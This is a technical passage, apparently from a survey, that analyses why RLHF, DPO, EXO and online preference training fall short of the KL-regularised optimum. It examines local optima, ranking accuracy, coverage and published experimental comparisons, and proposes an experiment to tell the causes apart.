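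Ji and colleagues propose efficient exact optimisation (EXO) to get RLHF's mode-seeking behaviour without reinforcement learning. EXO draws several responses to each prompt from the reference policy. It forms one distribution over these responses from the reward model's scores and another from the policy's log-ratios, then trains the policy to minimise the reverse KL between the two. With infinitely many responses, the gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL-regularised objective for any policy network. A second version of EXO learns directly from preference pairs.

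They compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat the preferred summaries in the dataset.

| Method | Trained on | Win rate according to the reward model | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| Generalised DPO | Reward model | 39.8% | 41.0% |
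| PPO | Reward model | 58.3% | 52.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 76.4% | 64.0% |

The comparison between generalised DPO and EXO is the most informative, since both learned from the same reward model and differ mainly in the direction of the divergence. In a separate film-review continuation task, generalised DPO got worse when the number of responses per prompt rose from four to eight, which Ji and colleagues attribute to mean-seeking. But the two losses have different gradients away from their minima, so the gap between the methods could reflect how quickly each loss trains as well as which policy it favours.

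### Error bounds with linear models

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds both kinds of shortfall, from limited data and from limited models. It studies rewards that are linear in d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, if both classes contain the right answer and optimisation is exact, the error from having only n preference pairs is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. Both methods have an additional error because the paper measures reward without the KL penalty included in their objectives.

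DPO's error falls faster as data accumulate, but it starts higher when β is small. Ignoring constants, with equal numbers of features and β = 0.1, DPO's bound is the smaller of the two only with more than 100 pairs per feature, or about 410,000 pairs for 4,096 features. A larger β would increase the error from the KL penalty. With the β that best balances these errors, DPO's bound is of order √(d_P/n), and which bound is smaller depends only on whether the reward or the policy needs more features.

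Nika and colleagues also drop the assumption of exact optimisation. They show that gradient descent on the reward loss, a version of natural policy gradient for RLHF's policy stage, and gradient descent on the DPO loss all converge exponentially fast. The result still assumes that the reward and policy classes contain the true reward and the optimal policy. Under that assumption, a log-linear policy has no bad local optimum, by the earlier argument about θ*, so the result addresses how fast training converges but not whether it can get stuck at a bad local optimum.

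If the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, RLHF has an error that no amount of data removes, while adjusting β can reduce the corresponding error in DPO. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' case of a weak reward model and an adequate policy. Nika and colleagues still assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy, so they don't cover the opposite case.

### Limits imposed by training

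Training constraints can keep a network from reaching the optimum even when the network can represent it. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that constraints such as early stopping and weight decay invalidate the step in DPO's derivation that replaces the reward with a policy. That step relies on the closed-form optimum over all policies. When a constraint rules out that optimum, the best remaining policy usually has a different form, and its log-ratio no longer equals the reward minus a constant.

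If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 1 and 0, then with β = 0.1, unconstrained RLHF and DPO both raise the log-odds of the better response to 10. Adding a weight decay penalty of 0.005 times the squared log-odds lowers the RLHF optimum to 3.04, a probability of 95%. The same penalty lowers the DPO optimum to 1.85, a probability of 86%, even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels. A weaker penalty for DPO would make the two methods agree on this prompt, but the same adjustment wouldn't generally work for prompts with other reward gaps.

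Hu and colleagues conclude that a loss like DPO's must be justified by its own properties rather than by its derivation. Real DPO runs nearly always have such constraints, and they are necessary when the labels are unanimous, because without them the loss has no minimum.

### If reinforcement learning doesn't find the best policy

Shi and colleagues' ranking for a weak policy assumes that RLHF finds the best policy for its reward. In their own example, this depends on sampling noise. At the reference policy, θ = 0, raising and lowering θ improve the objective equally, so the gradient is zero. With exact gradients, RLHF would never leave this point and would score 0.667, the same as DPO. But the reference is a minimum of the objective along θ, so random variation in the sampled responses would soon move the policy away from it, and RLHF would keep its advantage over DPO. With a step size of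 1, going from θ = 0.001 to θ = 1 takes about 50 steps.

The theorem favours RLHF when the reward is accurate and the policy is limited, but DPO does better in the length example, which meets both conditions. Starting from the reference, RLHF gets stuck at an objective of 0.995, while DPO reaches 1.09 if all three pairs are equally common. Minimising the forward KL would give 1.35, and gradient descent would reach that minimum from any start, because the forward KL is convex in the weights of a log-linear policy. RLHF's global optimum is higher, at 1.395, because RLHF is mode-seeking. But mode-seeking is also why RLHF gets stuck, since a policy that gives mostly short answers loses reward when it starts to move away from them.

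Other conclusions depend less on exact optimisation. If a weak reward model can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one, better reinforcement learning can't restore the distinction. Gopalan and colleagues' example of harm from DPO doesn't involve RLHF. They add that RLHF with an accurate reward never lowers the expected reward, and this doesn't require reaching the global optimum. The KL penalty is zero at the reference policy and never negative, so any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the KL-regularised objective has at least as high an expected reward. Gradient ascent with exact gradients and small enough steps satisfies this condition even if it ends at a spurious local optimum.

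The equality between RLHF and DPO for matching classes requires exact optimisation at every stage. In Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward result, the bound on the reward model's error doesn't depend on the policy stage, but the claim that RLHF then produces a better policy does.

Ji and colleagues' experiments suggest that PPO falls short in practice. PPO and EXO trained on the same reward model, yet EXO's summaries won more often according to a reward model trained on the same preferences. Win rates don't account for the KL penalty, so EXO might have moved further from the reference. In the film-review task, however, EXO also earned more of the true reward than PPO at the same divergence. Noisy gradient estimates, which Ji and colleagues give as their reason for avoiding reinforcement learning, fit these results better than a local optimum does. EXO's gradient approaches that of the KL-regularised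 objective as the number of sampled responses grows, so a local optimum that trapped PPO should tend to trap EXO as well.

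## Measuring how far trained models fall short

The toy examples have exact shortfalls because they have only a few responses. For a real model, the shortfall on a prompt is

β log Z(x) − J(π),

where β log Z(x) is the best score any policy can reach on the KL-regularised objective and J(π) is the trained policy's score. If the reward is available, J(π) is easy to estimate by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their rewards minus the KL penalty. The best score is much harder to estimate because Z(x) sums over every possible response.

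Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, but a few rare, good responses can dominate that average. In the earlier plateau example, the reference policy gives the good response once in 1,000 attempts. With β = 0.1, the best possible score is 0.31. A sample of 256 responses has a 77% chance of containing no good response, in which case the estimate is 0. If the sample contains one good response, the estimate is 0.45, and it is higher if there are more, so no sample of this size gives an estimate close to 0.31.

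The training loss alone doesn't show how far a policy is from the optimum. If 73% of labellers prefer the first response in every pair, no policy can bring the average DPO loss on fresh labels below 0.58. If all of them prefer it, the loss can always fall further. A loss of 0.58 could therefore mean that training has finished or that it has barely started. When several policies minimise the loss, it also doesn't show which one training has found.

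### Ranking accuracy and its ideal value

Z(x) cancels from the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use this to work out how a perfectly trained model would rank the responses in a preference pair. If a share α of people prefer y_w to y_l, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum that RLHF and DPO share satisfies

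π_opt(y_w|x) / π_opt(y_l|x) = ( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) · ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, a three-to-one preference multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 3^10, or about 59,000. The optimum then ranks the preferred response first unless the reference policy made the rejected one more than 59,000 times as probable.

A policy's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability. The ideal value is the optimum's ranking accuracy, which can be below 100%. Ranking accuracy is stricter than the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, which counts a pair as correct if tuning has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if the policy still favours the rejected response.

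Computing the ideal requires several votes per pair, and most preference datasets have only one. Chen and colleagues therefore used the AlpacaFarm validation set, which has four, to test open models with about 7 billion weights. They didn't know every model's β, so they computed the ideal for five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the lowest, median and highest results for whole responses and for average probabilities per token.

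| Model | Accuracy, whole responses | Ideal | Accuracy, per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

The models fall between 19 and 59 percentage points short of the median ideal. The ideal values are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote by four labellers as odds of about 1,000 to 1, and four labellers will often agree even when opinion is divided. At β = 0.1, odds of 1,000 to 1 shift the log-odds between the responses by 69, while a true preference of 80% shifts them by only 14.

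The whole-response figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The lowest ideal must belong to β = 10, where even a unanimous vote only doubles the odds. Doubling the odds could raise the corresponding untuned models' accuracy from 40–42% to 90% only if the preferred response were less probable by a factor of at most two in about half of all pairs. The probabilities of whole responses usually differ by far more, if only because the responses differ in length. The per-token ideals have a different problem, which is that Z(x) no longer cancels when each response's log-probability is divided by its own length.

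The comparison between tuned and untuned models doesn't depend on the ideal. DPO barely changed whole-response accuracy, which went from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tulu 2. But these figures are for a validation set, so the models may have failed to generalise from their training pairs.

### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues also measured rankings on training data. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, using three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference policy's wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest. The training loss fell steadily, mostly because DPO widened the margins of pairs already in the right order.

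Their explanation starts from c, the log of the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred one's under the reference policy. The trained policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, so the loss must fall further when the reference policy favours the rejected response more strongly. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula for the optimum on the same pairs, with β = 0.1.

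| c | Loss needed for the right ranking | Share of people who must agree for the optimum to rank the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

In one of the hardest pairs, c is 458. The preferred response is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Almost any particular long paragraph is less probable than that short reply. With β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10^−20 for the preferred response to become the more probable one. After training, the loss was 3.05, so DPO had moved the pair in the wrong direction.

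Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is "ill-formulated" for achieving high ranking accuracy. But the last column shows that the optimum would also leave many of these rankings wrong. For a rough estimate, suppose that 84% of people agree on every pair, which would give the 73% agreement between labellers reported for InstructGPT. Suppose also that the log-ratios follow a normal distribution around zero, with the spread Yang and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback. The optimum at β = 0.1 would then correct only about a quarter of the wrong rankings. DPO, which corrected under 10%, would still fall short, but by much less than it appears from the AlpacaFarm figures. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so its true ideal is unknown.

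DPO wasn't stuck at a local optimum in these runs, since the training loss could still fall. Training for longer corrected more rankings, but only after the model had begun to overfit, so limited data partly explains the shortfall.

Weak gradients also contribute to the shortfall. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, point out that DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, whether or not the policy ranks the pair correctly. The updates can therefore fade while the rejected response is still far more probable than the preferred one.

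AMaPO gives wrongly ranked pairs an extra target margin, and Deng and colleagues report better ranking accuracy. However, this changes the objective rather than improving how training reaches the same optimum. The KL-regularised objective is designed to preserve some of the reference policy's preferences, so correcting every ranking can increase the shortfall.

Ranking accuracy can also improve while the model's own responses get worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling. Pairs from a dataset give little information about the probability of other responses, so ranking accuracy can't show whether training has reached the wrong one of many minimisers. A plateau, a limited network or poor data can lower ranking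 accuracy, but a low score doesn't show which of them is responsible.

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) measured rankings on newer models. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on rankings of five responses, using five seeds. They prove that the optimal policy for their family of losses ranks responses correctly if β is small enough. For the KL-regularised objective, the corresponding condition is β < Δr/c when c is positive, so a pair with a reward gap Δr of 1 and c = 50 needs a β below 0.02. Their main comparison reports improvement over the untuned model, so it doesn't show how far the trained models remain from the ideal.

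### Reward against KL divergence

When the true reward is known, comparing policies can prove a shortfall without computing Z(x). For any given divergence from the reference policy, the closed-form optimum for some β achieves the highest possible average reward. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimum at β = 1 has an average reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32. The policy (0.22, 0.69, 0.09) has the same divergence but an average reward of only 0.87, because it puts most of its probability on B instead of C.

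Plotting reward against divergence for many runs shows how much reward each method achieves at a given divergence. If one method reaches a lower reward than another at the same divergence, it must have missed the optimum, and the difference is a lower bound on how far its reward falls short.

Rafailov and colleagues ran this comparison when they introduced DPO. GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from their first 2 to 8 tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs per opening. DPO used these pairs directly, while PPO used either a reward model trained on the same pairs or the classifier's own scores. They tried two versions of PPO with the true reward, a standard implementation and their own, which normalised rewards and had better-tuned settings.

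The comparison used 22 runs across all methods, with different levels of β or target divergence, and each policy was measured every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also beat PPO trained on the true reward. DPO did this even though its loss was not guaranteed to have a minimum at the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, because the labels always favoured the higher-scoring continuation.

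Most of the five causes can't explain why PPO with the true reward fell short. It used the true reward, so errors in a reward model and missing preference labels can't be to blame. The KL-regularised objective has only one optimal policy, so PPO can't have found a different but equally good one. DPO found a better policy with the same kind of network, so the network could represent one. That leaves optimisation error, including the effects of noisy gradients and poor settings, although some of the gap could come from how the methods generalised to the test prompts. The curves don't show whether PPO was on a plateau, at a local optimum or needed more training. They also don't show how far DPO was from the optimum.

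This is evidence about PPO as people implemented it in 2023, on one task and one small model. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several later comparisons with controlled data. Those comparisons involve other tasks, but they suggest the 2023 gap wasn't inherent to reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment in 2024, but their PPO used a learned reward model, so errors in that model may account for part of its shortfall.

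Another check is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It involves no reinforcement learning that could go wrong. In Ji and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the best of 128 summaries beat the dataset's preferred summary 75.8% of the time according to the reward model, compared with 58.3% for PPO. The reference policy could therefore already produce summaries that the reward model scored higher than PPO's. This doesn't prove that PPO fell short, because win rates leave out the KL penalty. Best-of-128 has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most log 128 − 127/128, about 3.9. A PPO policy with a higher divergence than that and a lower average reward than best-of-128 would certainly have fallen short.

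### Estimating the distance to the optimum

Ji and colleagues also estimated how closely trained policies matched the closed-form optimum. For one film-review prompt, they drew 256 responses from the reference policy and reweighted them to estimate both the optimum and the trained policies. They weighted each response in proportion to exp(r/β) for the optimum and to its probability ratio π/π_ref for a trained policy. The EXO policy closely matched the optimum on responses that the reference policy often gave. The DPO policy put too much probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gave.

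This result fits their account of DPO as mean-seeking, but it comes from a single prompt chosen at random, with a few more examples in an appendix. Like estimating Z(x) from 256 samples, the method ignores every response that the sample misses. It is most reliable when the policies have stayed close to the reference, which is also when a large shortfall is less likely.

A different check uses the trained policy's own responses. At the optimum, the penalised reward r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt, so any variation shows that the policy isn't optimal. For a policy near the optimum, the shortfall is approximately

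Var( penalised reward ) / (2β).

In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, this gives 0.305 for the reference policy, close to its true shortfall of 0.33. The calculation uses only quantities that an RLHF run already computes. With a learned reward model, it measures the distance to the optimum under that reward model, so it can't detect errors in the reward.

The check also fails at the local optimum in the length example. The policy there gives the long answer about once in 200 billion responses, so penalised reward barely varies across its sampled responses. The estimated shortfall is therefore almost zero, while the true shortfall is 0.40.

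A good response from another source can show that a trained policy is stuck below the global optimum. A policy that always gave a particular response y would score r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x), so the optimum must score at least that much. For the long answer, this bound is 1.395, while the trained policy scores 0.995. The bound is less useful for long texts because the KL penalty can be large. If a response has a log-probability of −100 under the reference policy and β is 0.05, the penalty subtracts 5 units of reward.

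### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would need a response set small enough to enumerate. With 16 allowed tokens and three-token responses, each prompt has 4,096 possible responses and about 8.4 million pairs. Researchers could then train an ordinary transformer and still compute the optimum, the exact gradient and the shortfall. They would choose the reward themselves and convert it to preference probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model.

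The models should range from one too small to represent the optimum to one with far more weights than it needs. To test what each model can represent, researchers could train it to copy the optimum directly and then improve it with exact gradients on the KL-regularised objective. If the resulting policy scores higher than an ordinary RLHF run on the same network, the difference is a lower bound on that run's optimisation error. The gap between the resulting policy's score and the optimum's is an upper bound on the shortfall due to misspecification.

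Each combination of model size, β and method would need dozens of seeds and several starting points, all with the same reference policy. Training could start from the reference policy, a model with some supervised training on good responses, or the copied optimum. RLHF should run with both exact and sampled gradients to measure the effect of noise, and with both true and learned rewards. DPO should run both on exact preference probabilities for all pairs and on a realistic dataset.

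| Cause | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Spurious local optimum | With exact gradients, some runs stop at a worse score, where the gradient is zero and no small change improves the objective |
| Plateau | The gradient is tiny, but a much longer run with exact gradients starts improving again |
| Many minimisers or none | DPO runs reach the same loss with different policies, or the margins keep growing |
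| Misspecification | Even the copied policy falls short, and larger models come closer |
| Too little data | The shortfall disappears when exact preferences for every pair replace the dataset |

Researchers should report the final score of every run as well as the average. If runs end at two separate optima, as in the length example, the average doesn't show this and doesn't match any run's score.

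Finding a good response among 4,096 is far easier than finding one among all possible responses of a hundred tokens, so success here wouldn't show that training works as well for real models. Repeating the experiment with responses of four and five tokens, which allow 65,536 and about a million possibilities, would show whether the shortfall grows with length. For longer responses, exact calculation soon becomes impractical, so researchers would have to compare each run with the best policy they could find by any method.

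## Why online training often beats offline training

Sampling fresh responses from the policy during training usually helps, which it would not do if RLHF and DPO had the same solution and training always reached it. Even *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which develops offline methods, acknowledges that online methods may often produce better results. The gap between online and offline results is the most direct practical test of the equivalences, and local optima are one of several possible explanations for it.

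### The same optimiser on different data

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training under conditions that should have made their results similar. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. Offline and online runs started from the same supervised checkpoint and used the same 92,900 preference pairs. The reward model was that checkpoint with one extra linear layer, trained on the same pairs. Both used DPO as the optimiser, so a badly tuned PPO could not affect the result.

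The offline arm trained directly on the original preference pairs. For the online arm, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and the worst as the preferred and rejected responses. They drew all the samples once, before training. Since the reward model was itself trained on the original pairs, the online arm received no new information about human preferences.

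GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts, with three training seeds per method. Online DPO won clearly more often than offline DPO after the same number of gradient steps. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, online DPO's lead in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. Training the offline DPO policy further with a round of online DPO also beat a second epoch of offline DPO.

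To check that online training had not merely exploited GPT-4o's tastes, they measured a combined objective, for which lower values are better:

KL(preference data ‖ policy) + β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The first term measures how badly the policy predicts the recorded preferences. Training the offline policy for an online round improved this objective too. The same network could therefore represent a better policy, so the offline policy was not the objective's global optimum. But offline DPO does not minimise this objective. Its loss contains no divergence averaged over the policy's own responses, so a policy could minimise the DPO loss without minimising this objective.

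The online and offline arms in Swamy and colleagues' experiment differed in more than their training data, although the paper says only the data differed. According to the appendix, the online arm used whichever policy had generated the samples as its reference. It also multiplied the logits by ten before computing probabilities, to match a sampling temperature of 0.1. For one-token responses, this means a given change in the logits changes the margin ten times as much. The arms also used different kinds of labels. The online arm always preferred the higher-scoring summary, however small its lead, and with such labels the DPO loss has no minimum. The gap between the arms is real, but the experiment does not compare two exact ways of reaching the optimum in the theorems.

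### Does offline training face more local minima?

One hypothesis that Swamy and colleagues consider is that offline training has to escape extra local minima. They wrongly attribute this argument to Xu and colleagues. The extra minimisers in Xu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 may favour responses missing from the data, but they are global minima, so a run that ends at one has already minimised the training loss. The hypothesis therefore needs separate evidence.

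Swamy and colleagues reply that their online and offline runs use the same optimiser for the same number of steps, so it is unclear how an equal number of online samples could make the optimisation easier. But different data give a different loss, and the loss determines where the local minima are.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely at first. A single weight θ sets their scores to θ(θ − 3)²/4 for A, 0 for B and θ for C. Training starts at θ = 0, with β = 1 and a step size of 1.

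| Training pairs | Where training goes | Loss on the original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original: A always beats B | Stops at θ = 1 | 0.313 |
| Fresh: C always beats B | Passes θ = 5 after about 150 steps | 0.007 |

A's score falls as θ goes from 1 to 3 and then rises without limit, so training on the original pairs leaves the weight stuck at 1. Training on the fresh pairs moves the weight past this dip, and it ends up fitting the original pairs better than it did after direct training on them. The example is contrived, but it shows that using the same optimiser and number of steps for both methods does not rule out the hypothesis.

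Extra data can make a solution easier to compute even when they add no information, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether this could explain the advantage of online training. They generated and labelled summaries for additional prompts, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely improved the win rate. This is evidence that the online arm did not need more redundant data. It does little to explain why the offline arm fell behind, because the first batch of online samples might already have removed whatever obstacle there was.

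A more direct test would compute the DPO loss of the online-trained policy on the offline pairs, with the original reference policy. If that loss were higher than the offline run's, the offline optimization would have worked, and the problem would be the loss or the data. If it were lower, the offline run would have fallen short on its own loss. Researchers would then have to continue the offline run for much longer, since one epoch may be too few steps. Swamy and colleagues' measurement of the combined objective is similar, but it doesn't use the loss this test needs.

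### Coverage

Song and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), attribute the gap to coverage. According to the summary of their theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to converge to the optimal policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Roughly, global coverage means that the data include every kind of response a policy might give, and partial coverage means that they include the kinds given by policies worth considering.

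According to Swamy and colleagues, the theorem depends on how each method keeps the policy near the reference. RLHF's KL penalty applies to whatever the policy produces, while DPO has no penalty for responses outside its data.

Online methods can also explore and discover good responses missing from the data, according to the proof sketch in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. This reason is less secure, because if the policy gives a good response only once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning starts on a plateau, as in the earlier two-response example. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, also describes online preference optimisation as limited by what the model produces. This training mostly reshapes the model's existing behaviour and does little to extend its range.

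Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), also from Song and colleagues, supplies the missing penalty directly. Its loss is

L_HyPO = L_DPO on the offline pairs + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) on fresh samples,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fresh samples need no labels. If poor regularisation caused the whole gap, this should remove it, but Swamy and colleagues cite experiments in which such a penalty did not completely close the gap. They add that SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy at all, does well on several benchmarks, and that online methods also win on tasks where staying near the reference matters little. Three of them, Swamy, Bagnell and Sun, are also authors of the coverage paper, and they still regard coverage as a contributing factor.

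Their objection that both arms of their own experiment used the same regulariser is weaker. DPO's regularisation acts through the responses in the training pairs, so when the policy itself generates those responses, the same formula constrains behaviour that the policy is likely to show.

### The policy's own responses

*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang et al., 2024) rejects other explanations and concludes that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that sampling from a policy cannot create information about human preferences. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling anything. This argument holds for an ideal learner with unlimited computation. But a gradient method's update depends on which responses it trains on, so it may benefit from samples that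 would be redundant for an ideal learner.

One experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports Tang and colleagues more than Swamy's team acknowledges. The experiment tested whether reward models help because they can learn from more varied data than policies can. The original preference pairs came from many different policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which both summaries came from the supervised checkpoint and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online DPO from that checkpoint then did only about as well as offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, because online DPO was in effect relabelling the same kind of samples. But the result also means that their main gap between online and offline DPO disappeared once offline DPO trained on the starting policy's own responses, even though online DPO still learned from the best and worst of 25 samples.

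Running a further round of online DPO on the offline DPO policy improved it. Offline DPO had already changed the policy that generated the samples for this round, so the improvement is also consistent with fresh responses having an advantage. It does not fit the idea that reward models help only because they can use wider data.

Tajwar and colleagues, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), point to responses outside the preference data. When the learned reward is highest there, online methods are better at reaching them. For this to improve the policy, the reward model has to generalise well to such responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model built from the same network:

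- a global model, which gives one score to a whole summary,
- a local model, whose score is the sum of a policy's token log-probabilities,
- DPO's implicit reward.

The global model predicted held-out preferences best and the DPO reward worst. The order was the same when each model was used to pick the best of N summaries from a policy, as long as N was large. So the reward model generalises better than the policy trained on the same data. It is still unclear why, given that both start from the same weights and are trained on the same pairs.

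### A simple reward model as a shortcut

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their account, training finds a simple reward function from relatively few examples, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. They formalise this with a theorem showing that, under realisability, RLHF with a restricted reward class returns the maximum-likelihood policy among those optimal for some reward in the class.

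Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of N summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues also made two predictions about when the gap between online and offline training should vanish.

In the first test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which take so little planning that writing them should be about as simple as judging them. A round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. The second test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written one. A reward model for this metric would have to encode the human summary, and any model that encoded it could write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, while another epoch of offline DPO helped slightly.

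Both tests agree with the hypothesis but don't isolate it, because they changed other things too. In the two-word test, there are far fewer possible summaries than full-length ones, so the same number of pairs covers them much better. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples from the starting policy, which is how the online arm normally gets its data. A reward model that cannot predict the human's wording may also just give poor labels.

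The hypothesis is also more closely tied to optimisation than Swamy and colleagues suggest when they describe the advantage as statistical. When the reward and policy classes match, exact maximum likelihood selects the same function from both, however simple or complicated it is. The reward stage therefore helps only if training favours simple reward functions over others that fit about as well. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent or the network's architecture causes this. If so, the equivalence fails because training does not behave like an exact optimiser with a unique solution, which can happen without any run being stuck at a local minimum.

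### Early comparisons of PPO and DPO

In 2024, models trained with DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. Xu and colleagues compared PPO, DPO and iterative DPO on dialogue and programming tasks. Iterative DPO generates and labels new responses after each round of training. The dialogue results below are for Llama 2 7B and the programming results are for Code Llama 34B.

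| Method | Helpful and harmless dialogue, reward | SafeRLHF, safe responses | APPS, introductory problems solved | CodeContests, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 52.1% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The APPS figures allow five programs per problem. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten.

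Refreshing the data closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO in dialogue reward and all of the gap in safety, although PPO's safe responses were considerably more helpful. It did not fix DPO's failure on code. The DPO model for CodeContests started from a model that solved 15.2% of the problems, but it ended up writing meaningless fragments and solving none. A run stuck near its starting point could not have lost that ability, so a better explanation is that the loss kept falling while probability moved to responses outside the data.

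DPO's results also depended on how closely its starting model matched the data. On SafeRLHF, its safety rate was 55.4% when training started from a general instruction model. The rate rose to 71.8% when Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned that model on the dataset's safe responses, and to 95.8% when they also removed pairs whose two responses had the same safety label. Narrow data hurt both DPO and PPO. With only one part of the dialogue dataset, DPO lost about 86% of its gain over supervised fine-tuning and PPO lost about 62%.

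These results are best read as a record of how particular training setups performed. PPO's success on code depended heavily on its settings. A basic version solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far below the supervised model. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference policy to 44.4%. The basic version scored lower than iterative DPO on these problems, though its dialogue reward of 0.706 was still higher than that of either form of DPO. The training budgets also differed. PPO trained for up to 16 epochs on code, while DPO trained for one and got worse with more. In the direct comparison on dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

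### What happens when the data are refreshed

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that generated the training responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In offline DPO, this model generated all the responses. In semi-online DPO, they copied the current weights to the generating model every 5, 10 or 100 steps, and in fully online DPO they did so at every step. They compared these with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

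For math problems, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair contained a correct response and an incorrect one. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of math problems, and scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o).

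| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the training data closes most of the gap between offline and online training. On Math500, refreshing it every 100 steps was enough to match fully online training. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 steps recovered 95% of online DPO's lead over offline DPO. On Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 steps recovered 39% of the lead, and refreshing every 5 steps recovered 95%. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and the better method varied by benchmark.

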